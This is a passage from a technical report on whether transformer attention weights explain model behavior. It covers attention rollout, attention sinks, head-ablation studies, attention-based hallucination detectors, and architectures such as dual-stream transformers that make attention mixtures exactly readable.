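Naim and Asher propose a version that does sum to 1, and offer a proof that it is never negative. The proof must contain an error, because the four tokens above provide a counterexample. If the computed weights are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, their method turns them into 0.73, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.23. (Vocabulary mixtures can also be non-unique, for the same reason, when the vocabulary has more items than an embedding has numbers.)

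### Content that came from somewhere else

Treating each position as its own token, as this report has so far, is accurate only in the first layer. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token influences each vector inside BERT, a 12-layer model. A position's own token accounted for a median of 30.6% of the influence after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token had more influence than the position's own at 30% of positions.

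The token's identity still mostly survived. A simple learned mapping could recover the original token from its last-layer vector 93% of the time. So the vector at "fell" is still recognizable as "fell", even though most of what shaped it came from other words.

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced attention rollout, which is meant to trace the content back to the input. The method averages the heads in each layer, then assumes that half of each new vector comes from attention and half from the vector that was already there, because a layer adds its output to the residual stream. If W is a layer's table of averaged weights and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every position as it is, the adjusted table is 0.5W + 0.5I. Multiplying the adjusted tables of successive layers sums the weights of all the paths from an input token to a later position.

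Here is a calculation for two layers, with invented weights:

| | cup | fell | it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 weights at "fell" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Layer 1 weights at "it" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Layer 2 weights at "it" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Rollout at "it" | 0.285 | 0.275 | 0.440 |

After the second layer, "cup" has a slightly larger share of the vector at "it" than "fell" does, even though "it" appears to draw mostly on "fell" in that layer. After the adjustment, "it" takes 0.05 from the position of "cup", 0.4 from "fell" and 0.55 from itself. The vector at "fell" already has a 0.45 share of "cup", and the one at "it" has a 0.1 share, so the total share of "cup" is 0.05 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.285.

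Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a blank and measured the effect on the prediction. In the last layer, these effects had a correlation of 0.29 with raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. The improvement didn't carry over to DistilBERT on movie reviews, where both measures correlated only weakly with gradients in the last layer (0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention).

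Attention rollout uses only attention weights, so it ignores the lengths of value vectors, the feed-forward networks and the differences between heads. It also assumes an even split between attention and the residual stream. If a layer adds a vector much shorter than the one already in the stream, rollout exaggerates the mixing. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore presents its results as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the hidden states evolve.

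Rollout also produces a single map whichever answer the model favors, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out. It can't show which words supported "positive" and which supported "negative". This may partly explain its poor results in *AtMan* (2023), which adapted it to models that generate text. Rollout had an average precision of 23.1 at locating the relevant words in a question-answering task, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which changes attention and observes the effect on the output.

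### Attention sinks

Models that write from left to right pose another problem for rollout. Suppose every position after the first gives the first token a weight of 0.8 in every layer. Rollout then attributes 40% of each vector to that token after one layer, and more than 99% after ten. Weights this large are common. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that about 78% of the 16,128 heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B give the first token an average weight above 0.8. The first token is usually a marker for the beginning of the text, with no meaning of its own.

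An attention sink is a token that attracts a lot of attention without being informative. Sinks can form after the start of a sequence. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that they form on language tags and punctuation in the translation model NLLB-200.

Sinks seem to exist mainly because a head has no other way to add almost nothing to the residual stream. Its weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Google's Gemma 7B that focuses sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise puts its weight on the first token. The first token's value vector was the shortest of all and the apostrophe's was the longest, so the head adds very little by default.

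In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proves this intuition for a task where the model must output the average of the preceding tokens at one special trigger position and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer model puts noticeable weight on ordinary tokens where it should output zero, the values of those tokens must be close to zero, and the model then can't compute their average at the trigger. At non-trigger positions, it must therefore put nearly all the weight on the first token, whose content it never needs. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees a sink only at some position in at least one layer. Ran-Milo also shows that a model can solve the task without a sink if its attention weights don't have to sum to 1.

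Experiments on trained models fit this account. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained a series of language models with 7 billion parameters. In the standard version, a measure of how many heads have sinks was 46%. When the researchers added a gate that lets the model scale down a head's output based on the current context, the measure fell to 4.5%, and the model predicted text just as well.

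Researchers agree less on what the ability to do nothing is for. Barbero and colleagues argue that it keeps deep models from blending all their tokens together. In Gemma 7B, changing one word of a prompt affected much more of the model if they had removed the first token. They also found more sinks in larger models and in small models trained on longer texts, and concluded that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts. Sun and colleagues instead link sinks to short-range prediction, where a head has to ignore distant words. When they trained a model only on predictions with at least about a thousand tokens of context, the sink measure fell from 46% to 13%, again with no loss in performance. That is hard to reconcile with Barbero and colleagues' conclusion, although both groups agree that sinks limit how much a head takes from the context.

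Deleting the first token from the heat map and rescaling the other weights can make a nearly inactive head look decisive. If a head gives 0.97 to the first token, 0.02 to "key" and 0.01 to "box", rescaling raises the weight on "key" to 0.67. Some sinks may also carry information. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two competing interpretations in the literature, that the sink is an empty position and that the model uses it to store information for later. For models that process images and text, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work that supports the second interpretation.

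A model can depend on a sink even when the sink adds little to the output. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model on texts that always began with the marker, then removed the marker at test time. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Part of this may be because the model had never seen a text without the marker. But removing a sink also shifts its weight onto other tokens, whose vectors are not short. Norms measure only what each token adds, so they miss how a sink limits what other tokens add by taking up attention weight.

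### Why this position, and what happens next

An attention weight doesn't record what made the query and the key match. Suppose the first number in a key is high when the token is a noun, and the second is high when the token is recent. A query of (1, 1) gives a score of 2 to both (2, 0), an older noun, and (0, 2), a recent word that isn't a noun. The two tokens receive equal weights for different reasons. Real keys often have 64 or 128 numbers, few of which have an obvious meaning.

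Attention sinks are one case where researchers have traced the reason for a weight, and most of the explanation lies outside the attention weights. Sun and colleagues studied how sinks form in the Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention in the early layers transforms it in the same way in every text. This moves its vector toward a particular direction, and an early feed-forward network adds enormous values to a few entries of vectors that point that way. Before the next attention step, the model rescales every vector to a standard length. This shrinks the first token's other entries to almost nothing, so its vector is nearly the same whatever the token is. Its key is therefore almost constant, and some heads have learned queries that match it better than they match the keys of ordinary tokens.

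The meaning of the first token has almost no effect on this process. In the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, at least 98% of vocabulary items developed the enormous values when placed first, but rarely elsewhere. A reader who saw a large weight on the word "Paris" at the start of a prompt could easily mistake it for evidence that the model was using the word's meaning.

After attention gathers content, the feed-forward network can respond to combinations of it. For example, a unit could compute max(0, h + d − 1), where h is 1 if attention has brought in "hot" and d is 1 if it has brought in "dog". The unit outputs 1 if both words are present and 0 otherwise, so it could add information about food that neither word would trigger alone. Attention weights would show that the model drew on "hot" and "dog", but not whether it then represented the food or an overheated animal.

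This non-linear step seems to matter a lot for prediction. When Sun and colleagues replaced the feed-forward networks in their model with a single linear layer, perplexity rose from 10.1 to 12.5. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so the simpler model's predictions were noticeably less certain.

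## Do attention patterns show how current language models reach an answer?

Attention patterns often show where a language model gets a piece of information, but they don't reliably show whether its answer depends on that information. The 2019 dispute was mostly about small classifiers, and later experiments on models that generate text have had mixed results. In one study, increasing attention to certain words had little net effect. In another, researchers used attention patterns to find candidate attention heads, then showed that disabling three of them stops a model from recognizing its own correct answers. None of these experiments used one of the most capable models of the day.

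### Increasing attention to function words

Average attention falls quickly with distance. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, a token 50 positions back receives about 90% less attention than one five positions back. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) asked whether this decline limits what a model can use. They focused on function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks). They hypothesized that these tokens act as relays, which gather information from the surrounding words and make it available to later positions after direct attention to those words has faded.

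If so, more attention to function tokens should help. Dangal and Shakya added a constant to the score of every function token before softmax, in every head of every layer. The largest constant they tried was 2, which multiplies a token's weight by about 7.4 before rescaling. They then checked that the weights had changed, since otherwise a null result could just mean that the intervention had failed. At function tokens five positions back, average attention rose by 16% in Meta's OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24% in Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B.

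GPT-2 and LLaMA-1B did not improve significantly at any distance. OPT improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but got slightly worse at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points, though this result comes from only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive".

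The design is better than a simple correlation, but the evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The paper confirms the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while the relay hypothesis is mainly about longer distances. It reports the outcomes as changes in "degradation", which it defines only as the decline in attention, so it's unclear what behavior was measured. A uniform push on every head could also help some heads while disrupting others.

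A separate experiment measured behavior directly. The models read four facts about people with invented names and had to rank the right name above the other three, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. When the fact was 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded in 84% of trials and LLaMA-1B in 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya call this their strongest evidence that the decline in attention doesn't determine retrieval. But attention at that distance had declined by 82% in OPT and 90% in LLaMA-1B, so the model that kept more of its attention also retrieved more facts, as one would expect if attention mattered. A better argument for their view is that both models became more accurate at longer distances even though attention fell, but the gaps between the facts also grew, which complicates the comparison.

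Adding new commas at clause boundaries worked better than pushing attention toward existing tokens. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the extra commas lowered the probability of the target word by 0.007, while extra content words lowered it by 0.029. Dangal and Shakya infer that function tokens matter more for the information their vectors accumulate than for the attention they receive. However, the content words were inserted at random positions, so placement may explain some of the difference.

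The models in these experiments had between 82 million and 3.2 billion parameters, were not trained to follow instructions, and read at most 512 tokens. The researchers warn against extending the findings to frontier models.

*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) also found a mismatch between attention and behavior. It compared five kinds of message inserted into a model's context in 36 matched cases. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on behavior, and the only kind that changed behavior received less. The study averaged attention over all the heads in one layer, so attention in individual heads could still have tracked the effect.

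### Finding the heads that check an answer

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 3 billion parameters to play CountDown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 20, 14 and 40 can reach 28 with 40 × 14 / 20. The model tries one combination after another and labels each attempt "this works" or "not 28", so it is easy to see when it checks an answer.

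Because the target number is in the prompt, the researchers expected the model to check an attempt by attending back to that number. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 put at least 10% of their attention on the target when the model had just found a correct solution. The researchers then disabled these heads in 300 cases that the model had originally solved and recognized as solved. With all 33 disabled, the model almost always rejected its correct solution and kept searching.

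They then used the model's weights to narrow the list. Some units in the later feed-forward networks promote words such as "success", and the researchers ranked the 33 heads by how strongly each would activate those units. Disabling just three heads, all in the same layer, stopped the model from recognizing correct answers. Disabling the feed-forward units made the model less confident but usually left "this" as its top prediction.

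Attention patterns helped here by narrowing 576 heads to 33 candidates. But the patterns couldn't show that the model relied on any of them, or that disabling just three would stop the checking. Those three heads aren't the whole mechanism, since disabling other small groups, found by ranking the candidates differently, also stopped the checking.

The same approach worked less well on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. With a lower threshold of 5%, 552 of its 1,920 heads qualified, and the researchers could only narrow these down to 351. Disabling those heads usually made the model reject a correct answer at first, but it then corrected itself. The task also suited attention analysis unusually well because the text contained a target number for heads to attend to, which is missing when a model has to check an answer against general knowledge.

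Correlations between attention patterns and correct answers can be misleading about what an attention head does. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) sorted the attention patterns of StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models with up to 15 billion parameters, into recurring types. A classifier given only these types was 55% to 70% accurate at predicting whether the model had completed a piece of Java code correctly. Guessing would score 50%, because half of the completions were correct.

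The researchers then disabled the heads that were most useful for this prediction. On one task, disabling a few of them produced a net gain of 271 correct answers in 2,000 attempts, about 13.6%. This happened whether the heads' patterns were associated with wrong answers or right ones, so the correlation didn't reliably show which heads were worth keeping. Disabling too many heads made the model lose all its correct answers. The researchers suspect that disabling a few helps by settling a competition between mechanisms, but they haven't tested this.

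### What summary statistics can't detect

Some tools for detecting hallucinations (confident false statements) compress each head's table of attention weights into a few numbers. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) describes one called LapEigvals, which treats the tokens as a network and the weights as its links. It uses the largest eigenvalues of each network's Laplacian, a matrix derived from the network, because hallucinations may be related to bottlenecks in the flow of information.

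In *Self-Attention as Transport*, Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) prove that many statistics of this kind can't detect which way information flows. The proof covers any statistic that depends only on the table's singular values, which measure how much the table, treated as a matrix, stretches vectors in different directions. Transposing the table swaps its rows and columns, so if "it" attended to "cup", "cup" now attends to "it". The singular values stay the same, so these statistics do too.

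Here is the calculation for two tokens, where the second attends to the first and nothing else happens:

M = [0 0; 1 0] and Mᵀ = [0 1; 0 0]

The singular values of M are the square roots of the eigenvalues of MᵀM, which is [1 0; 0 0]. For the reversed table, the product is MMᵀ, which is [0 0; 0 1]. Both products have eigenvalues 1 and 0, so any statistic based on these eigenvalues is the same for both directions. The theorem also covers statistics based on the eigenvalues of the average of M and Mᵀ, because reversing the direction doesn't change that average.

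According to Dahlem and colleagues, the limit applies to LapEigvals and to the attention analysis in another detector, LLM-Check. It doesn't apply in the same sense to EigenTrack or to the rest of LLM-Check, which analyze hidden states. It also doesn't apply to a person reading individual weights, since the table records which position attended to which.

The theorem may matter less for models that write from left to right. Their tokens can't attend to later ones, so the reverse of an ordinary attention table could never occur. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a detector would confuse two patterns that such a model could produce. It is more relevant to models like BERT, which read in both directions.

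In the same paper's experiments, attention was typically too concentrated on a few tokens in one set of hallucinations, HaluEval, and typically too spread out in another, MedHallu. A detector that flags concentrated attention would work on HaluEval but tend to flag correct answers instead of hallucinations on MedHallu. Dahlem and colleagues estimate that it takes 50 to 100 labeled examples to determine which pattern indicates hallucination.

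Answer length can also confound tests of whether attention patterns reveal errors. On HaluEval, length alone achieved an AUROC (the probability of ranking a random hallucination above a random correct answer) of 0.96. After the researchers controlled for length and used the labels to choose whether high or low values indicated a hallucination, their attention statistics scored 0.62 to 0.84. These statistics contain some information about errors, but they ignore the value vectors, so they would miss an error that comes from the content a head passes on.

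### Why a head attends where it does

When a model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", its attention weights show that it drew on the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended to that word rather than another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method at Anthropic to explain this and applied it to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model.

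The method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to express each internal vector as a sum of a few recurring components, called features. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. An attention score before softmax is a product of the vectors at two positions, so if each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum of terms, one for each pair of features. The table below simplifies the "Sally" example and uses invented numbers.

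| | "Sally": a name | "Sally": the name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| Second "Aunt": a name should come next | 1.5 | 0 |
| Second "Aunt": an aunt or uncle is being named | 0 | 2.5 |

The total score is 4, mostly from the match on aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the matching step in the relevant heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts.

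They had to change roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect, apparently because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. So if disabling a single head has little effect, it is risky to conclude that the head was irrelevant.

In another example, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the question says red. Some heads attend from the color to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they clash. When the researchers replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads, the attention shifted from the first group to the second and the answer changed to "No". They found no clear evidence of the more obvious method, which is to recall the color of bananas and compare it with the color in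 the question. A reader who sees the color attending to "banana" therefore has to know which kind of head it is to tell whether the two fit.

The method explains each attention score separately, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of every competing position. The autoencoder also leaves part of each vector unexplained. In a multiple-choice question, the researchers could show that the model attends to the option marked by a "correct answer" feature, but the unexplained part kept them from tracing how the model determined which option was correct.

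*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, by Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), describes a method that needs no autoencoder. Researchers specify a feature in advance, then compare query-key pairs that match on it with pairs that don't. The team used the method on Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B in a task where the models had to name the box that contained an item such as jam. Some heads found the box partly by the item's identity and partly by its place in the list. Swapping both kinds of information between two boxes moved most, but not all, of the attention from one to the other. The method can therefore measure how much of an attention score remains unexplained, but it can't find features that researchers haven't specified.

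### Explanations that fail on other inputs

An explanation that works on one example may not hold in general. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined four attention heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku across a wide range of text. Earlier work had described one of them as helping to measure the width of a line. They found that it also connects the pieces of years and long words. For example, the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first.

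The attention patterns and the feature analysis both suggested that the head did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. The researchers didn't notice that the head attended strongly only up to 1986 until they tested each year in turn. Verifying any claim about what a head does would require testing the whole range of inputs the claim covers.

Another head seemed to attend to the item that doesn't belong in a group. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities in one country, although one of the cities was elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the head's attention from the country's name was stronger to the foreign city than to any of the others. But the pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head gave a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the unrelated word "a".

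The explanation was that an earlier head had copied information about Zambia from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, to the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the later head's weight on "a" fell to 0.08. Nobody could have worked out the explanation from the tokens and the later head's weights alone, which is an example of the problem that attention rollout tries to address.

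### Larger models

None of these studies covers a frontier model. The largest model of known size is Llama 3.1 70B, which *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) studied in the reverse of the usual order. It first corrupted different parts of the prompt to find heads with statistically significant causal effects, then examined what those heads attended to. So researchers can combine interventions and attention patterns at that scale, but Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku both date from 2024 and are far behind the best current models.

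Tools for tracing attention automatically have mostly been applied to much smaller models. A team at Fudan University extended Anthropic's circuit-tracing method, which maps how features influence one another, to include interpretable attention. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Independent researchers can't run this analysis on a model they can reach only through a company's interface, because the interface doesn't provide the attention weights.

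It is unclear how the findings would change in a frontier model. In StarCoder2, the heads that best distinguished right from wrong answers made up a smaller share of all heads in the larger models, which might make them easier to isolate. The CountDown study suggests the opposite, since the 14-billion-parameter model had hundreds of candidate heads and recovered from its errors. The effect of text length is also unknown. Katzy and colleagues used 256 tokens at a time and Dangal and Shakya at most 512, while current models often work with many thousands. Luger and colleagues note that heads that often attend over long distances have received less study.

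## How do symbolic constraints make a model's internal steps readable?

A symbolic constraint can limit what attention moves, so that a weight on a word refers only to that word. In Kerce and Fox's strictest design, an attention head can write only a mixture of original token embeddings, and its attention weights are the exact coefficients of that mixture. A person can therefore read what each head copies, but not why those words received their weights. The model also has a feed-forward network that can add any kind of content.

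### Two streams instead of one

The dual-stream transformer splits the residual stream x at each position in two:

x = xₜ + xₑ

The token stream xₜ starts as the token's embedding, and the context stream xₑ starts at zero. A rule about which parts of the model can write to each stream keeps them separate. Both are full-length vectors, so the split doesn't reserve some entries for words and others for context.

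Queries, keys and the feed-forward network use the sum of the streams, but values come from the token stream alone. The design has two modes, which differ in where attention writes its output.

| | Token-factor mode | Frozen-token-stream mode |
|---|---|---|
| Source of queries and keys | xₜ + xₑ | xₜ + xₑ |
| Source of values | xₜ, which changes in every layer | xₜ, which is always the original embedding |
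| Attention writes to | xₜ | xₑ |
| Feed-forward network reads | xₜ + xₑ | xₜ + xₑ |
| Feed-forward network writes to | xₑ | xₑ |
| Output layer reads | xₜ + xₑ | xₜ + xₑ |

In token-factor mode, the token stream at "fell" can contain some of "cup" after one layer, and the next layer's values then contain it too. Freezing the token stream prevents this by keeping its vectors fixed as a text passes through the layers. Training still adjusts the embeddings.

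Kerce and Fox's late-fusion architecture combines a frozen token stream with separate attention heads and an unrestricted feed-forward network. "Late fusion" means that the streams merge only at the output layer, which is true of the token stream because nothing writes to it. But the queries, keys and feed-forward network use the sum of the streams in every layer, so the context stream takes in information about the words from the start.

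The late-fusion paper is inconsistent about which stream attention updates. In the main text, attention adds its output to the context stream. In the appendix, under a heading that names the late-fusion model, attention updates only the token stream. The appendix then describes a frozen variant in which attention writes to the context stream again. A frozen design only makes sense if attention writes to the context stream, because the token stream can't stay frozen if attention updates it.

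In token-factor mode, the token stream holds everything attention has moved, and the context stream holds everything the feed-forward network has produced. In the frozen mode, both end up in the context stream, so someone inspecting the model can't separate them by looking only at the finished vector and has to record each head's output as the model computes it.

### Four levels of mixing between heads

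The dual-stream design divides every vector into equal slices, one for each head. With eight heads, a 512-entry vector has slices of 64 entries each. In a standard transformer, the value and output matrices can move content freely between slices. The dual-stream design restricts these matrices to one of four levels. The table shows what each level could do to a vector with two slices, (1, 2; 3, 4).

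| Level | What the matrix can do | Learned numbers (512 entries, 8 heads) | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Nothing | 0 | (1, 2; 3, 4) |
| Independent | Transform each slice separately | 32,768 | (2, 1; 6, 8) |
| Kronecker | Multiply whole slices by single numbers and add them together | 64 | (−0.5, 0; 3, 4) |
| Dense | Combine any entries | 262,144 | (4, 3; 2, 1) |

The independent result swaps the entries of one slice and doubles the other. The Kronecker result replaces (1, 2) with (1, 2) − 0.5 × (3, 4). It is named after the Kronecker product, which here expands an 8 × 8 table of numbers into a full matrix by applying each number to an entire slice.

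The levels don't quite form a nested hierarchy, although their designers present them as one in which each level can do everything the level above it can. Independent mixing can swap two entries within a slice, which Kronecker mixing can't do, but only Kronecker mixing can move content between slices.

Under independent mixing, a head's attention weights are still shares, but of transformed slices instead of the embeddings. If the token stream is frozen, a word's transformed slice is the same wherever the word occurs, so a person can look it up in a list. Each layer needs its own list because each has its own matrices.

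Kronecker mixing is harder to read. Suppose a head gives "dog" a weight of 0.4, and the output matrix multiplies that head's slice by −0.5 before adding it to another slice. The coefficient of "dog" there is −0.2, which can't be read as a share because it is negative. The value matrix can also move content from one head's slice into another's before attention is applied. A person can still calculate where the content came from because all these numbers are visible, but the attention weights alone aren't enough.

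### From attention weights to exact coefficients

The strongest guarantee needs a frozen token stream and identity mixing for both values and outputs. Consider one head at position i. Let αᵢⱼ be its weight on position j, tⱼ the token at j, and s(v) the head's slice of the embedding of vocabulary item v. No matrix changes the values or the result, so the head writes

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ s(tⱼ)

Every occurrence of a word has the same slice, so the weights on repeated words can be added together. Define mᵢ(v) as the sum of αᵢⱼ over all positions j where tⱼ = v. Then

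oᵢ = Σᵥ mᵢ(v) s(v)

The coefficients mᵢ(v) describe that head's vocabulary mixture. They can't be negative, because softmax never produces a negative weight. They sum to 1, because each position holds exactly one token and the weights over all positions sum to 1. They are exact, because the calculation only regroups the terms of the original sum. Any vocabulary item that hasn't appeared in the text has a coefficient of zero.

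Here is an example with two heads, four-entry embeddings and invented numbers. The model is processing "cat" in the sentence "the dog saw the cat".

| Token | Slice for head 1 | Coefficient in head 1 | Slice for head 2 | Coefficient in head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | (0, 1) | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 |
| dog | (2, 1) | 0.4 | (1, 0) | 0.1 |
| saw | (0, 3) | 0.2 | (2, 2) | 0.1 |
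| cat | (1, 2) | 0.1 | (0, 3) | 0.4 |
| Output | (1.2, 1.2) | | (0.3, 1.8) | |

Attention adds (1.2, 1.2; 0.3, 1.8) to the context stream at "cat". A reader can correctly report that head 1 wrote 40% "dog" and head 2 wrote 10% "dog".

The guarantee applies to each head's output, but not to the combined output of several heads. If these four words are the entire vocabulary, the only weights on the full embeddings that reproduce the whole vector are 0.42 for "the", 0.18 for "dog", 0.06 for "saw" and 0.42 for "cat". These weights sum to 1.08, so the whole vector is not a mixture, and the weight for "dog" differs from its weight in either head.

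The same calculation works in every layer because the values are always the original embeddings. After six layers, attention has added six mixtures to each slice of the context stream, so the coefficients for that slice add up to 6.

Token-factor mode also allows exact coefficients under identity mixing, but they take more work to calculate. In a model with one head, each layer adds the attention-weighted average of the token stream to the token stream itself. Attention rollout uses the same calculation as an approximation for ordinary transformers, but halves the result in each layer. With the weights from the earlier rollout example, the token stream at "it" after two layers would be exactly 1.14 × "cup" + 1.10 × "fell" + 1.76 × "it", or four times the rollout shares. With several heads, each slice needs its own calculation.

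### Conditions that are easy to break

Two details could change what the coefficients refer to. The dual-stream version rescales each slice of the token stream to a standard size before computing the values, so its heads mix rescaled slices rather than raw embeddings. The late-fusion version uses raw values, but it is unclear whether its token stream includes the position encoding. The stream contains only token embeddings in the formulas, but also the position encoding in a comparison table.

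If the token stream includes a vector pⱼ for each position, the two occurrences of "the" have different values. Head 1 would then write 0.3 × "the" + 0.1 × p₁ + 0.2 × p₄, along with weighted position vectors for the other words. The word coefficients would still be correct, but they would no longer describe everything the head wrote.

It is also unclear whether the trained late-fusion model meets the identity condition. According to the appendix, every frozen model uses identity value and output matrices. But Kerce and Fox also compare two frozen models that supposedly differ only in whether attention mixing is dense (21.2 million parameters) or independent (18.5 million). If the value and output matrices were the identity in both, the difference of 2.7 million would have to come from the query and key matrices, which contain at most about 1.8 million parameters in a six-layer model with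 384-entry vectors. Unless the models differ in some other way, the trained models don't match the stated design, so an auditor would need to check the code before relying on the derivation.

### The same idea in other designs

Other researchers have used fixed word vectors as values for reasons unrelated to inspection. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to solve logic problems with variable names it had never seen in training. They added a copy-attention step near the output that directly computes a weighted average of the input embeddings, as in the derivation above, but the rest of the model is an ordinary transformer.

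The analysis also shows when attention to a word makes the model more likely to write it. If the embeddings are nearly at right angles and have nearly the same length, focusing sharply on "dog" raises the score of "dog" and has little direct effect on other words. Without these conditions, copying "dog" might raise the score of "puppy" just as much. An exact coefficient therefore identifies what a head copied without establishing how that affects the prediction.

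*Value Residual Learning* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SVFormer, a model in which every later layer reuses the first layer's values. This nearly halves the memory needed for stored keys and values, but SVFormer needs 12.2% more parameters to predict text as well as a standard model. The shared values are token embeddings multiplied by a learned matrix, so each head mixes fixed word vectors. But an output matrix and a feed-forward network then transform the mixture, and SVFormer wasn't designed to keep the result readable.

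### Why a head chose those words

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed that the way an attention head selects positions is separable from what it copies from them. The frozen design simplifies only the copying.

Choosing positions is also fairly simple in the first layer, because the context stream is still zero and the score between two tokens depends only on the tokens and their positions. Elhage and colleagues analyzed small attention-only models in which a table with an entry for every pair of vocabulary items captures these scores. For a vocabulary of 32,000 items, the table would have about a billion entries per head, too many for a person to read, though a program could search them. From the second layer on, queries and keys also depend on the context stream, so the score between the same two words can change with the rest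 of the text.

In the frozen design, values never include the context stream, so anything the model computes at one position can reach another position only by changing attention weights. Suppose a text mentions a "bank" and the model has inferred from nearby words that it is a river bank. A later position in an ordinary transformer can copy a vector that includes this meaning, but in the frozen design it can copy only the plain embedding of "bank".

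But the key at "bank" can still depend on the meaning. A later head might give "bank" a weight of 0.6 when it is a river bank and 0.4 when it is a financial one, and the feed-forward network at the later position could respond to that difference. A reader would see the exact coefficient for "bank", 0.6, but couldn't tell that it also signals "river". The later position could instead attend directly to "river", which would be easy to see, but the design doesn't require this.

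*Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) is the closest precedent and has the same limitation. Its models represent each word by several fixed vectors, usually 16, which capture different aspects of the word's use. One vector for "science" is associated with words such as "fiction" and "denial", and another with "replication" and "citation". The model predicts the next word from a non-negative weighted sum of these vectors. For each of the 16 aspects, the weights across the text sum to 1.

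The output layer of a Backpack receives only a weighted sum of vectors for the words in the context, so a person can calculate exactly how each vector raises or lowers the score of every possible next word. Editing a vector also has a predictable effect, though its strength varies with the context. For example, when researchers edited the vectors for "MacBook" to associate it with HP, the model wrote about the MacBook as an HP product.

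The reasoning about context still happens in a standard transformer, which computes the weights and accounts for 124 million of the largest model's 170 million parameters. The Hewitt design therefore makes the last step fully readable but leaves most of the model as opaque as before.

### What the feed-forward network adds

In Kerce and Fox's design, the output receives content from the feed-forward network as well as from attention mixtures. The feed-forward network can write vectors that aren't close to any word's embedding. Kerce and Fox describe its role as adding content beyond what attention brings in from the input, but they did not analyze that content.

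The output layer then takes the sum of the two streams as input. Because the contributions are added together, someone who has recorded them can calculate how much of each word's score comes from the readable parts. The final normalization complicates this only slightly, since it rescales all the contributions at a position together. The next table shows an invented example for "The dog chased the".

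| Contribution to the score | "cat" | "ball" |
|---|---|---|
| Token stream and attention mixtures | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Feed-forward networks | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Total | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The readable part favors "cat", but the model predicts "ball", so a person who read every coefficient correctly would still get the model's prediction wrong. The calculation at least makes this gap visible. A small contribution from the feed-forward networks would be some reassurance, but it wouldn't prove that they didn't matter, because their output in earlier layers also affects the queries and keys, and therefore the attention mixtures.

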